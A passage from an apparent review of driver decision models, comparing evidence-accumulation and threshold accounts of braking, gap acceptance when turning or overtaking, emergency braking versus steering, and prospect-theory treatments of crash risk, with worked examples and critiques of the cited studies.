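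A threshold model with noise can also produce this pattern. If a person responds whenever a noisy looming signal exceeds a threshold, a slow approach allows more time for a large random value to occur, so responses also come at weaker looming. Markkula, Uludağ and colleagues therefore compared a noisy threshold model with an accumulator that had the same number of parameters. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score in which lower is better and each extra parameter adds two points. The accumulator scored better for all but one participant, by 43 points on average. Letting the gain vary randomly from trial to trial improved the score by another 29 points. Adding leak or a minimum level of looming did not help, although the researchers expect that leak might matter for slower approaches than they tested.

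Participants also wore scalp electrodes. In earlier experiments, a positive voltage over the top and back of the head had built up while people made a decision and peaked when they responded. It rose for longer when the evidence was weak, so it looked like a recording of the running total. The looming experiment produced a similar peak, but the voltage began to rise less than half a second before the key press in all four conditions, although average response times ranged from 1.1 to 2.4 s. Its average starting time relative to the key press differed by at most 22 ms between conditions. The running total in the fitted model starts to rise much earlier than that, and rises for longer when the image grows slowly.

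The model did predict when the voltage began to rise. The researchers refitted the models to these onset times, using the 17 people whose onsets they could estimate reliably, and the accumulation model again did better than the threshold model. They suggest that one group of brain circuits accumulates looming and passes on only the result, and that a second, quick accumulation then leads to the key press. They proposed this after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

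The experiment is strong evidence that people accumulate looming when they are waiting for it. However, it involved no braking, and the participants expected the looming. A driver may also see a gap closing for some time before deciding that braking is necessary.

### Fitting the accounts to braking

When drivers brake depends on their preferences as well as their perception. Markkula used data from another test-track study, in which Kiefer and colleagues asked drivers following a mock-up of a car to wait until the last moment at which they could still brake normally. In nine conditions, both vehicles travelled at 30, 45 or 60 mph before the mock-up braked at one of three rates. An accumulator of inverse tau, with the same parameter values throughout, explained 91 per cent of the variation in how strong looming was when drivers began to brake.

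The same model braked much earlier than people did in three conditions where the mock-up was stationary. The fitted values may explain this. The boundary was 0.0888 and the offset was close to zero, so the modelled driver brakes when the image of the car ahead has grown by only about 10 per cent. When the car ahead brakes from the same speed, looming starts at zero and that growth takes a while. A stationary car looms throughout the approach, so the modelled driver collects enough evidence almost at once. Markkula acknowledged that the mismatch could point to a basic flaw in the approach, but also that drivers may use other cues or that the task may have been unnatural.

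In *Using perceptual cues for brake response to a lead vehicle*, Xue, Markkula and colleagues (2018) fitted threshold models and accumulator models to the same braking responses. In a simulator in Beijing, 46 drivers followed a car that braked nine times, at 2, 4 or 6 m/s² from three different speeds. They chose their own following distance and did not know that the car would brake. Fitting the models to all 336 usable responses took too much computation, so the researchers used 133 responses whose speed and headway were close to the average for their condition.

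Their threshold model triggers braking when looming plus random noise exceeds a set value. The accumulator is the equation with gain and offset, with the boundary at 1. A further version adds evidence from the brake lights on some occasions. These are the AIC scores, for each measure of looming:

| Model | Expansion rate | Inverse tau |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 520.3 | 493.7 |
| Accumulator | 436.1 | 427.4 |
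| Accumulator with brake lights | 427.1 | 424.1 |

Both accumulator models fit much better than the threshold models. The threshold model braked later than people in the gentlest conditions and earlier than people in the most urgent one, as expected if drivers accumulate evidence. Inverse tau had a lower AIC than expansion rate in every row, but by only three points in the last. By the usual reading of AIC, a three-point difference makes inverse tau about 4.5 times as likely to be the better choice. It is still unclear which cue drivers use, since Markkula, Engström and colleagues found that the two measures described real emergencies about equally well.

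In the inverse tau accumulator without brake lights, the fitted offset M is unexpectedly negative, at −0.625. Because the equation subtracts M, the total rises by 0.625 every second even when there is no looming, and this rise alone would bring it to the boundary in 1.6 s. The fit could not have produced an offset that holds back weak looming, because the search covered only values of M at or below zero. In this model, the driver begins to prepare a braking response when the car ahead starts to brake, and looming speeds up this preparation. The model is therefore partly a reaction-time account, even though it accumulates evidence.

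Xue and colleagues then compared their best accumulator with a multilevel regression on all 336 responses. The regression predicts response time from the lead car's speed, deceleration and distance, with an adjustment for each driver. For a car 30 m ahead travelling at 60 km/h, it predicts 1.37 s when the car brakes at 2 m/s² and 1.17 s when it brakes at 6 m/s². The regression did better than the accumulator, with a lower AIC (1304.3 against 1386.3) and a lower mean squared error (0.12 against 0.18), which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.35 s against 0.42 s.

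The comparison somewhat favours the regression, because the researchers fitted it to the full data, whereas the accumulator kept its parameter values from the smaller set. The accumulator's predictions were worst for drivers who followed much more closely or much further back than those in the smaller set. This is still a real weakness, because a model that describes the mechanism should extend to new situations. The regression is also limited, because it gives every situation the same symmetrical spread of response times, while the accumulator's spread is asymmetrical and changes with urgency.

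Durrani, Lee and Shah (2021), in *Predicting driver reaction time and deceleration*, tested all three accounts on 50 drivers in a simulator, in four scenarios that included a braking car and a stopped one. The accumulated inverse tau when drivers responded was closer to constant than either inverse tau itself or the time since they could first perceive the change, neither of which was constant. It was more consistent when drivers approached a slower or stopped car than when the car ahead braked. The researchers compared these measures without fitting a model.

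In *Applying the Accumulator model to predict driver's reaction time based on looming* (2023), Durrani and Lee then used data from the same 50 drivers to compare an accumulator with the Wiedemann model, a widely used car-following model in which drivers react when looming crosses a threshold. The accumulator had lower prediction errors, including for responses not used in the fitting. They estimated separate parameters for each drive, and fitted the release of the accelerator separately from the start of braking. Their success behind stopped cars therefore does not resolve Markkula's difficulty that a single set of parameter values could not cover both braking and stationary cars.

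Looming also helps predict how drivers respond when driving automation fails without warning. Safe-D National UTC (2021), a transport research centre in the United States, reported that models based on looming described these responses better than a standard reaction time did.

### How strong the case against thresholds is

Bontje and colleagues found seven publications that compare evidence accumulation with a fixed perceptual threshold. Five support accumulation, and a sixth, a 2024 car-following model by Durrani and Lee, shows a partial improvement. The seventh, by Tian and colleagues in 2025, supports the threshold. In that study of pedestrians crossing in front of a yielding vehicle, a choice model with a perceptual threshold matched the pedestrians' behaviour in more conditions than an accumulator did. However, Tian and colleagues took the accumulator's parameters from earlier work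 without refitting them, which put it at a disadvantage.

Three of the five favourable results come from fitting both kinds of model to the same data. The other two are less direct because they come from comparing patterns by eye. Two of the five concern steering. The direct evidence on braking is limited to the simulator experiments of Xue and colleagues and of Durrani and Lee, which had 96 drivers in total.

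The results are not independent either. The two publications by Durrani and Lee's group analyse the same data. The other three share an author, Gustav Markkula, who also co-wrote the review. Of the 28 publications the review covers, 23 share at least one author with it. The 28 publications use 26 datasets, eight of which appear in more than one publication. Shared authorship can favour a model, because its developers usually know best how to make it fit and may not take the same care with competing models.

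The ten publications that tested an accumulation model on new data offer a partial safeguard. Four predicted further responses from the same source, three applied the model to a separate dataset, and four predicted a condition deliberately left out (one publication did two of these). Both direct comparisons on braking are among the four that used the same source, so neither shows that the fitted values carry over to another simulator or to the road.

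Evidence from real crashes remains indirect. In 2021, Svärd and colleagues fitted accumulator models to real crashes, mainly to study glances away from the road, but they compared these models only with one another. Comparing a threshold model with an accumulator model on the same crashes would give more direct evidence.

### What brake lights add

Brake lights are the most obvious signal that the car ahead is slowing, but they do not show how hard it is braking. In an accumulation model, they can add to the evidence from looming, but it is unclear whether they do so in practice.

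In the inverse tau model of Xue and colleagues, the brake lights add 0.5 to the drift on 77.5 per cent of occasions. Together with the offset, this would bring the total to the boundary in about 1.1 s without any looming, compared with about 2.4 s when the driver ignores the lights. Yet the brake-light term improves the AIC by only three points, probably because the offset in the simpler model already pushes towards braking from the moment the lights come on. The fit therefore cannot easily separate a response to the lights from a general readiness to brake once the car ahead changes its behaviour.

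Xue and colleagues also found that the model without brake lights fitted slightly better when looming was weakest, and suggested that drivers may respond less to the lights of a car that is further away. They did not establish whether the 77.5 per cent means about three-quarters of drivers use the lights or each driver uses them about three-quarters of the time.

According to Bontje and colleagues, brake lights made no measurable contribution in Durrani and Lee's closely related 2023 model. Their 2024 paper, *A new car-following model with incorporation of Markkula's framework of sensorimotor control*, includes the lights again, with mixed results.

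In real emergencies, the lead vehicle's brake lights seem to explain little about when drivers start to brake. Markkula, Engström and colleagues could time the braking in 264 events. The lights were on throughout 59 per cent of these and off throughout 7 per cent, so a change in the lights could not have prompted the response. In the remaining 34 per cent, the lights came on while the driver was watching, but the driver usually braked more than a second later, and sometimes five or six seconds later.

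Selection bias matters more for brake lights than for looming. A driver who brakes promptly when the lights come on rarely ends up in a near-crash, so the database consists largely of cases in which the lights failed to produce a quick response. The results show that brake lights do not determine when drivers respond in emergencies, but they give little indication of how often the lights prevent an emergency.

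Experiments could settle the question by separating brake lights from looming, for example with a car that slows without lights or shows its lights without slowing. The detection experiments had no brake lights, and in most braking experiments the lights come on just as looming begins.

### Expectation and surprise

The meaning of a brake light depends on what the driver expects. A driver approaching a red traffic light may already have eased off when the car in front brakes, so it makes little sense to time a reaction from the brake lights. Engström and colleagues raise the same problem with a car on a side road that fails to give way. The driver on the main road has seen the car for some time, but has a reason to brake only when it no longer behaves like a car that is going to stop.

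Engström and colleagues at Waymo propose that surprise triggers a driver's response, where surprise means evidence that conflicts with the driver's beliefs about what will happen. One measure of surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the driver gave to an observation, which is 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for 1 per cent. Another is how far the observation changes the driver's beliefs. If the evidence matches what the driver expected, the belief stays the same and the driver carries on as planned. Conflicting evidence shifts the belief, and if a collision is near, the driver brakes or swerves once the new belief is strong enough.

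Belief updating of this kind can be a form of evidence accumulation. Suppose a driver on an open road thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the car ahead will brake, while a driver approaching a junction thinks the chance is 50 per cent. Suppose also that each tenth of a second of looming is three times as likely if the car is braking as if it is not. The odds of braking then triple every tenth of a second. If both drivers act when they are 95 per cent sure, the one at the junction needs 0.3 s of looming and the one on the open road needs 0.7 s. Because the odds are repeatedly multiplied by three, their logarithm grows by a fixed amount each time, like a running total whose starting point is set by the driver's expectation.

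This account covers both the effect of urgency and Green's finding about expectation. Strong looming changes a driver's belief faster, and a driver who expects trouble needs a smaller change in belief before braking. The account also applies beyond rear-end conflicts, because a car that fails to give way can surprise a driver before it produces much looming.

Engström and colleagues fitted a much simpler version of the theory to human drivers. Annotators watched SHRP2 crashes and near-crashes and marked when surprising evidence began to build up, following rules for each type of conflict. The researchers then fitted a linear regression in which response time increases with the duration of the build-up, and this described the responses better than a fixed reaction time. Waymo's NIEON model uses this linear rule.

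They also built a computational version, which accumulates surprise relative to a trained network's predictions, but they fitted its accumulator to response times generated by the regression rather than to the drivers' own. The data from real drivers support the link between slow conflicts and slow responses, but do not yet show that accumulated surprise produces it.

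## Choosing between actions: crossing a gap, overtaking, braking or steering

A driver behind a braking car mainly has to decide when to act, but a driver who wants to turn across oncoming traffic or overtake on a two-lane road also has to decide whether to act, while the gap shrinks. Traffic researchers call this choice gap acceptance. They usually model it with the "go" and "stay" boundaries described earlier and a drift that depends on the combined gap, which is time-to-arrival plus weighted distance. The evidence favours going as long as the combined gap is above a critical value.

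### One left turn, step by step

Bontje and Zgonnikov (2024), in *How Sure is the Driver?*, fitted a model of this kind to 17 drivers in a simulator. In one turn, a driver waits behind a truck at a junction, and the truck pulls away to reveal an oncoming car 90 m and 6.5 s away. The fitted weight on distance is 0.109 per metre, so the combined gap is 6.5 + 0.109 × 90, or 16.3. The model subtracts the fitted critical value of 14.0 and multiplies the difference by 1.12, also a fitted value, which gives a drift of 2.6 per second towards "go".

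The two boundaries also depend on the combined gap g:

±1.41 / (1 + exp(−0.396(g − 14.0))).

They start at 1.01 on either side of zero. The combined gap shrinks by 2.5 every second, so the drift weakens and the boundaries move inwards. Without noise, the total meets the "go" boundary after 0.44 s, when the boundary has come down to 0.87. Non-decision time adds 1.51 s. If the car appears 70 m and 5.5 s away instead, the same driver waits:

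| | 90 m, 6.5 s | 70 m, 5.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Combined gap at the start | 16.3 | 13.1 |
| Drift at the start | 2.6 | −1.0 |
| Boundaries at the start | ±1.01 | ±0.58 |
| Total reaches a boundary after | 0.44 s ("go") | 0.34 s ("stay") |
| Driver responds after | 1.95 s | 1.85 s |

Noise can change these outcomes. If the drift and boundaries for the smaller gap kept their starting values, the total would reach the "go" boundary first in about one case in four.

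The non-decision time is about three times the upper end of the usual range in laboratory tasks. Evidence accumulation therefore accounts for less than half a second of a response that takes nearly two seconds. Drivers reported their choice by pressing a button on the steering wheel, which Bontje and Zgonnikov acknowledge may have added a separate stage to the decision.

### Why longer gaps can mean slower decisions

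In the left-turn experiment by Zgonnikov and colleagues, 16 drivers each made 120 left turns. An oncoming car appeared 90, 120 or 150 m away, with a time-to-arrival of 4, 5 or 6 s, and kept a constant speed. In the 1,878 turns analysed, drivers turned before the car passed 47 per cent of the time. They did so more often when the car was further away in distance or time. They also took longer to go when the time-to-arrival was longer, but distance had no detectable effect on their response times.

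A longer time-to-arrival is better evidence for going, so with a fixed boundary it should make "go" responses faster. They were slower, which a falling boundary can explain. With the illustrative values used earlier (a greatest height of 2, falling to half when the car is 3 s away), the boundary starts at 1.46 for a car 4 s away and at 1.91 for a car 6 s away, so drivers with more time can collect more evidence before they go.

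The researchers fitted the model to each driver separately and reproduced the response times of all 16, including some who seemed to judge mostly by distance. They also fitted two simpler models with a fixed boundary, one with a constant drift and the other with a drift that followed the gap. Both matched the drivers' choices as well as the full model did, but neither reproduced the rise in response times, so the experiment's evidence for the falling boundary comes only from the response times.

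As a further check, the researchers predicted each of the nine combinations of distance and time from the other eight, using data averaged over drivers. The predictions were reasonable, and the worst was for a car 150 m and 4 s away, travelling at 135 km/h.

### When the oncoming car brakes

*Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* (Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an automated car could influence a driver's choice by changing its speed. Nineteen drivers waited to turn left as the car approached from 80 m away, with a time-to-arrival of 4.5 or 5.5 s. In some trials the car kept its speed. In others it braked at 4 m/s² for one second and then recovered (a "deceleration nudge"), or did the reverse. In the rest it braked or accelerated for two seconds.

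The nudge made the odds of going about 1.6 times as high, and two seconds of braking made them about 4.5 times as high. A brief acceleration had no detectable effect. Drivers could press a button whenever the car's behaviour seemed confusing, and they pressed it mostly after the two-second braking, when they had decided to wait.

Drivers in this experiment pressed another button when they decided to stay, so the researchers had response times for both choices. "Go" responses came about a second sooner than "stay" responses. The researchers compared eight models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which, like the AIC, gives better models lower scores but usually penalises extra parameters more heavily. These are the scores of the four models without a separate term for the car's acceleration:

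| | Start midway | Start shifted towards "go" |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed boundary | 5050 | 4610 |
| Falling boundary | 5072 | 4622 |

Shifting the starting point improved the score by about 440 points, while letting the boundary fall made it slightly worse. Adding an acceleration term worsened every model's score by 10 to 18 points. Drivers seemed to respond to braking only through its effect on time-to-arrival and distance.

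In the best model, the evidence total starts 67 per cent of the way to the "go" boundary. For a car 80 m and 5.5 s away, the drift is 0.55 × (5.5 + 0.005 × 80 − 6.8), or about −0.5 per second, so the evidence favours staying from the start. If the drift stayed at that value, the total would still reach "go" first 63 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent if it started midway between the boundaries. In this model, most drivers who turn in front of a car at constant speed do so because they were already inclined to go and noise pushed the total over the "go" boundary before the drift could carry it to "stay".

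When the car brakes, the drift rises. After 1.25 s, the drift is −0.2 with a deceleration nudge instead of −1.2. Two seconds of braking raise the time-to-arrival to 8.4 s and make the drift positive, so drivers who have not yet committed to staying begin to lean towards going. The experiment showed a corresponding second cluster of late "go" responses in this condition. The model also predicted choices in the two nudge conditions, which the researchers had not used to fit it, but its "stay" responses to the deceleration nudge were 0.3 to 0.4 s too slow.

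The size of the shift in starting point is less certain. The researchers timed "go" by the accelerator and "stay" by a button, and a button press is less practised and may take longer. They also had no usable time for 30 per cent of "go" decisions, often because the driver was already pressing the accelerator when the car came into view. Measurement is unlikely to explain the whole difference between "go" and "stay" times, because Bontje and Zgonnikov used buttons for both choices and their regression still implies that "stay" responses came 0.6 to 0.8 s later at the gaps they tested.

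The model also cannot reverse a decision. Even when a simulated car slowed from 15 to 2.5 m/s, the model produced a "stay" decision in 2 per cent of cases, because the accumulated evidence had reached the "stay" boundary early on. The model does not represent what the driver thinks the other driver intends.

### Overtaking and the driver's own speed

Unlike a driver waiting to turn left, a driver about to overtake is already moving. Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2023), in *A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking*, analysed 1,758 decisions from an earlier simulator experiment with 25 drivers. Faster drivers accepted more gaps and accepted them sooner, but took no more or less time to reject them.

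The researchers built eight models in which the driver's initial speed could affect the drift, the boundary, the starting point or several of these. They checked each model against six patterns in the data. Of the four models whose starting point depended on speed, three reproduced all six patterns and the other reproduced five. Models with a constant starting point did not reproduce response times well, even when speed affected the drift. In the simplest successful model, the total starts about 41 per cent of the way to "overtake" at 12 m/s and 69 per cent of the way at 18 m/s.

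*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) reports a new experiment with 30 drivers. The car ahead slowed from 60 to 45 km/h to encourage them to pass. As they pulled out to look, an oncoming car appeared 240 or 280 m away, with a time-to-arrival of 6 or 10 s. In some trials it braked at 2.5 or 5 m/s² for two seconds and then returned to its original speed. In half of the trials the drivers believed a person was driving it, because the experimenter sat at a second, unconnected simulator and pretended to steer.

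Neither the braking nor the supposed human driver changed the drivers' choices detectably. The starting point that depends on speed again improved the fit.

The lack of any response to braking is surprising, since the same manoeuvre worked at junctions. Distance may partly explain this. A car 1.8 m wide that is 240 m and 6 s away produces an expansion rate of about 0.001 rad/s, well below the 0.003 rad/s at which people waiting for looming detect it. In the nudging experiment, the rate was already above 0.004 rad/s when the car appeared. However, the overtaking drivers accepted 10 s gaps more often than 6 s gaps, so they must have picked up some information about time.

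### Do the boundaries really fall?

The overtaking studies reached different conclusions about the boundary. In 2023, Mohammad and colleagues fitted only models with falling boundaries. In 2024 they also tested a fixed boundary and found that a falling one did not improve the fit. According to Bontje and colleagues, the fixed boundary fitted the 2023 data about as well as a falling one, and the researchers preferred it because it is simpler.

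The 2023 values already suggested this. In the simplest successful model, the boundary drops by only about 1 per cent for each unit by which the combined gap shrinks, compared with 11 to 23 per cent per unit at the start in the left turn described above. The boundary is therefore practically fixed during a decision, although the model uses extra parameters to let it move.

The two left-turn studies also disagree, and the nudging team suggests two reasons. In its study, the oncoming car started closer, which may have changed how much time pressure drivers felt. The team also had response times for "stay" decisions, which limit the range of boundaries that fit the data. The mathematics of the model provides a further reason. With a constant drift and a midway start, wrong choices take as long on average as right ones, and both take longest when the evidence is nearly balanced. Even with a fixed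 boundary, "go" responses therefore slow down as a gap improves from far too small to borderline, and speed up again only when the gap is clearly safe.

Clearly safe gaps are therefore the best test of a falling boundary. The original left-turn experiment included gaps of up to 6 s and 150 m, and fixed boundaries failed there. In the nudging experiment, the best model's drift was negative for every car that kept a constant speed, so those trials could not distinguish well between fixed and falling boundaries. Bontje and Zgonnikov measured both response times and found that they rose with time-to-arrival and distance, a pattern that falling boundaries explain, but they did not fit a fixed boundary for comparison.

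Studies of pedestrians also disagree about whether the boundary falls. Bontje and colleagues report that Ma and colleagues (2025) found a better fit with a falling boundary. Theisen and colleagues (2024) showed 130 people videos of approaching cars online. They found that fixed boundaries estimated separately for each condition fitted best on two of three criteria.

In those separate estimates, people required the least evidence at intermediate times-to-arrival and more at both short and long ones, so the boundary is U-shaped when plotted against time-to-arrival. Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same shape when drivers had to stop or go at a yellow light. The falling boundaries in use cannot produce this shape, because they are S-shaped curves that are always higher when the gap is larger. The slope of such a curve is kb(1 − b/b₀), where b is the current height and b₀ the greatest height.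 Because b lies between 0 and b₀, the slope has the same sign everywhere, and no choice of k, b₀ or the midpoint can make the curve U-shaped.

A low boundary at intermediate gaps would make sense if people avoid deliberating for long when the evidence is nearly balanced. It could also be an artefact, because an error in the estimated drift can shift the estimated boundary. The U shape comes from comparing conditions, so it does not show how the boundary changes during a single decision.

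### What confidence ratings add

Choices and response times are not always enough to identify the kind of accumulation behind them. Bontje and Zgonnikov compared the drift-diffusion model with a race model, in which "go" and "stay" each have a running total and the first to reach its boundary determines the choice. Both models fitted the choices and response times about equally well, with an error of 1.53 for the drift-diffusion model, which had seven parameters, and 1.45 for the race model, which had ten.

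The drivers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each turn. With larger gaps, they were more confident about going and less confident about staying. Their confidence was lower when they took longer to decide.

The researchers kept the fitted decision models and added a rule that converts accumulated evidence into a confidence rating. In the drift-diffusion model, accumulated evidence always equals the boundary at the moment of decision. A larger gap means a higher boundary, so this version predicts more confidence in staying when the gap is large, the opposite of what drivers reported. Its typical error was 0.40 points. Letting evidence accumulate for another second after the decision reduced the error to 0.11. During that second, evidence that still favours going can pull the total back after a driver has chosen to stay, which lowers confidence. The race model's error was 0.26 at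 the moment of decision and 0.27 with the extra second.

The ratings favour a single evidence total that keeps accumulating after the decision, but their timing weakens this conclusion. The researchers asked drivers how confident they had been when they decided, and drivers answered only after completing the turn, when they had seen how it went. Their experience of the turn could have changed their ratings in a way that looks like continued accumulation.

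### Braking or steering in an emergency

The same model can describe a choice between two evasive actions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios*, put 58 drivers in a simulator and exposed each of them to three emergencies:

| Emergency | Braked | Steered | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in from 20 m away | 54 | 4 | 2 |
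| Car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² | 9 | 49 | 18 |
| Car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary obstacle | 12 | 46 | 12 |

Li and colleagues reported the same experiment in 2024. The two papers also give the same parameter estimates for the car braking ahead, so they count as one piece of evidence.

In the 2025 model, one boundary represents steering and the other braking. The model uses the driver's initial speed to convert distances into time headways, as a separate term in the drift and the boundary, and to set the starting point, which moves towards steering as speed rises. Li and colleagues compared several versions, and Bontje and colleagues report that only those with a speed-dependent starting point and a drift that depended on both surrounding vehicles reproduced the faster braking at higher speeds.

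The model did best when the car ahead braked. Drivers responded sooner at higher speeds, and at the highest speeds drivers who braked responded sooner than those who steered. The model's response times showed both trends, and its proportions of braking and steering were close to the observed ones.

The fitted parameters are harder to interpret. After a cut-in at 30 m/s, the total starts about nine-tenths of the way to the steering boundary but drifts strongly towards braking. Huang and colleagues interpret this as drivers first considering steering and then rejecting it. But only four drivers steered, and the fit estimated 11 parameters from 58 responses. For the stationary obstacle, the researchers describe an initial lean towards braking, but their published formula and values give a slight lean towards steering at every speed they tested. They also describe the choices for this obstacle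 as roughly evenly split, but their counts are 12 and 46. The model allows the boundary to fall, but for the cut-in it stays at its maximum height throughout.

The cut-in also showed the model's main failure. Huang and colleagues compared its choices with those of two car-following models that cannot steer, the Intelligent Driver Model and Gipps's model. At the two lower speeds every driver braked, so the car-following models were right every time and the accumulation model was right about 95 per cent of the time. At the two higher speeds roughly one driver in ten steered. The accumulation model was then right in 85 and 87 per cent of cases, and the car-following models in 88 and 91 per cent. One would expect scores like these if the accumulation model steered about 5 per cent of the time, regardless of which drivers did.

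Huang and colleagues emphasise that their accumulation model never crashed in the simulated cut-ins, while the conventional models crashed in up to 2.7 per cent of runs at the higher speeds. This is a doubtful advantage for a model of human drivers, since two of the 58 real drivers crashed. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers fitted their model to these drivers but gave the Intelligent Driver Model standard parameter values from earlier work.

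The researchers also adjust the drift, boundary and starting point to match each driver's sensitivity to risk. They infer this sensitivity from how hard the driver braked and swerved in the same emergencies, so this adjustment cannot show that the model would predict a driver's next response.

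## Nonlinear risk utilities: prospect theory applied to driving

Models of gap acceptance convert time and distance into evidence, but they contain no explicit term for what the driver could gain or lose. A driver who overtakes a lorry may save half a minute but has a very small chance of dying. Models of choice under risk describe how much each of these outcomes counts in the decision. Driver modellers have mostly used prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose between gambles.

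### Expected utility and prospect theory

The oldest rule for comparing gambles is to multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the products, which gives the expected value. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli replaced the amount of money with its utility, which grows more slowly as the amount rises. The expected utility of an option is

EU = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ and u(xᵢ) is its utility. Experiments later found that people depart from this rule in regular ways. For example, raising the chance of a prize from 99 to 100 per cent affects choices more than raising it from 10 to 11 per cent, although expected utility treats the two increases alike.

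Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, made two changes to expected utility. First, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, not final states. With the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated, the value function is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x, and v(−x) = −2.25 x^0.88 for a loss of x.

With an exponent of 0.88, people are less sensitive to a change the further it lies from the reference point, so a gain of 200 is worth only 1.84 times as much as a gain of 100. The loss-aversion factor of 2.25 means that losing 100 counts 2.25 times as much as gaining 100.

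Second, a decision weight replaces each probability:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c).

The estimate of c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For losses, the weights are:

| Probability of the loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0084 | 8.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.9 |

People therefore act as if rare losses were more likely than they are and common losses less likely. The 1992 version applies w to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of losing at least a certain amount. With only one gain and one loss, w applies directly to the probability of each.

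### One overtaking decision

Suppose that overtaking a lorry gains a driver 20 units with probability 0.999 and costs 10,000 units in a crash with probability 0.001. Staying behind the lorry is worth 0. The expected value of overtaking is

0.999 × 20 − 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ +10,

so a driver who maximises expected value goes. Under the 1992 parameters, the gain has a value of 14.0 and a weight of 0.977, while the crash has a value of −7,450 and a weight of 0.0084. The total is

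13.6 − 62.7 ≈ −49,

and the driver stays.

Probability weighting produces nearly all of this reversal. With the same value function but unweighted probabilities, the total would be +6.5 and the driver would go. Loss aversion only slightly more than offsets the curvature, which shrinks the large loss, so the crash ends up 534 times as large as the gain, compared with 500 times in the original units.

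The driver with the 1992 parameters overtakes only if the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 9,000, while the driver who maximises expected value accepts a chance of up to 1 in 500. A third driver, who treats the crash as impossible, gives it a weight of zero and overtakes, because the value of overtaking is then +14.

The chance of a crash in an ordinary manoeuvre is usually far below 1 in 1,000, and prospect theory's weighting formula exaggerates probabilities more as they get smaller. It gives a one-in-a-million loss 72 times the weight its probability warrants. Tversky and Kahneman warn that their function behaves badly near zero, where people may greatly overweight a probability or ignore it, so the theory is least certain for the probabilities typical of crashes.

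### Do drivers overweight a crash or ignore it?

Driver modellers have used both assumptions. Sun and colleagues, who built the takeover model, list variants of prospect theory and the underweighting of rare events among earlier models of boundedly rational drivers. The two assumptions lead to opposite choices for the overtaking driver.

The evidence that people underweight rare events comes from experiments in which they have to discover the odds for themselves. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students a set of choices between two options. Half read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half sampled each option by pressing its button as often as they liked, then made one choice that counted for money. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Of those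 who read the description, 64 per cent took the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who had sampled. The groups differed in the direction that underweighting predicts in all six problems, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

Small samples explain at least part of the result. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button. With seven draws, the chance of never seeing a 1-in-10 event is 48 per cent. In the experiment, 78 per cent of the students met the rare event less often than its probability implied. When the rare event was a bad outcome, these students chose the option containing it 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the others.

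Fox and Hadar therefore argued that the students had unrepresentative samples and did not underweight rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that sampling error does not fully explain the underweighting. If unrepresentative samples are the whole explanation, a driver modeller could keep prospect theory's weighting function and apply it to the probability that the driver believes. If people also underweight the events they have sampled, the weighting function has the wrong shape for decisions from experience.

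Hertwig and colleagues give crossing a busy street as an example of a decision from experience, and familiar driving manoeuvres are similar. A driver who overtakes 500 times with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash each time has a 61 per cent chance of never crashing. If drivers judged the danger only from their own crash records, most would conclude that there was none.

However, drivers also learn about risk from near misses, and from road signs, driving lessons and news reports that describe dangers they have never met. They can also see how close the oncoming car is, which tells them more about the current gap than the average outcome of earlier ones does. Underweighting therefore seems more plausible for a routine manoeuvre that has always gone well, and overweighting for an unfamiliar hazard that someone has pointed out. This prediction is an extrapolation from gambles. A direct test would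 show drivers identical gaps, tell one group the collision risk and let another group learn it from experience.

### Car following as a risky choice

Researchers have applied prospect theory to car following, speed choice, merging and lane changing. Hamdar and Mahmassani (2014), in *From Behavioral Psychology to Acceleration Modeling*, developed a car-following model that they and colleagues had proposed in 2008. At each moment, the driver tends towards the acceleration a with the highest utility:

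U(a) = V(a) − w_c p_c(a).

V(a) is the value of speeding up or slowing down, p_c(a) is the driver's estimate of the chance of hitting the car ahead, and w_c is the weight given to a crash. The driver's present speed is the reference point, so acceleration counts as a gain and braking as a loss. With a in m/s², the value is

V(a) = a [w_m + (1 − w_m)(1 + tanh a)/2] (1 + a²)^((γ − 1)/2),

where w_m is the weight of losses relative to gains and γ sets the curvature. The starting values are w_m = 4 and γ = 0.3. With these, accelerating at 1 m/s² is worth +1.1 and braking at 1 m/s² is worth −2.9. Doubling the rates changes the values to +1.2 and −4.5.

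The driver estimates the chance of a crash by looking 5 s ahead and assuming that the car in front keeps its speed, which the driver knows only to within about 8 per cent. Drivers keep a gap because the crash term grows as they get closer, and the model has no rule that forces a safe distance. At 20 m/s behind a car travelling at the same speed, the starting values give a gap of 39 m, where the driver's estimated chance of a crash within 5 s is about three in a million.

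The model then multiplies this probability, without a decision weight, by a crash weight of 100,000. The crash weight must therefore represent both how bad a crash would be and any tendency to overweight small risks. Loss aversion has little effect on the steady gap. Removing it by lowering w_m from 4 to 1 lengthens the gap only from 39 to 41 m.

Hamdar and Mahmassani fitted the model separately to each driver in two 15-minute recordings of evening rush-hour traffic on a Californian motorway, filmed from a tall building in 2005. The average loss weight was 3.97 in one recording and 3.85 in the other. They concluded that drivers give losses of speed about four times the weight of gains.

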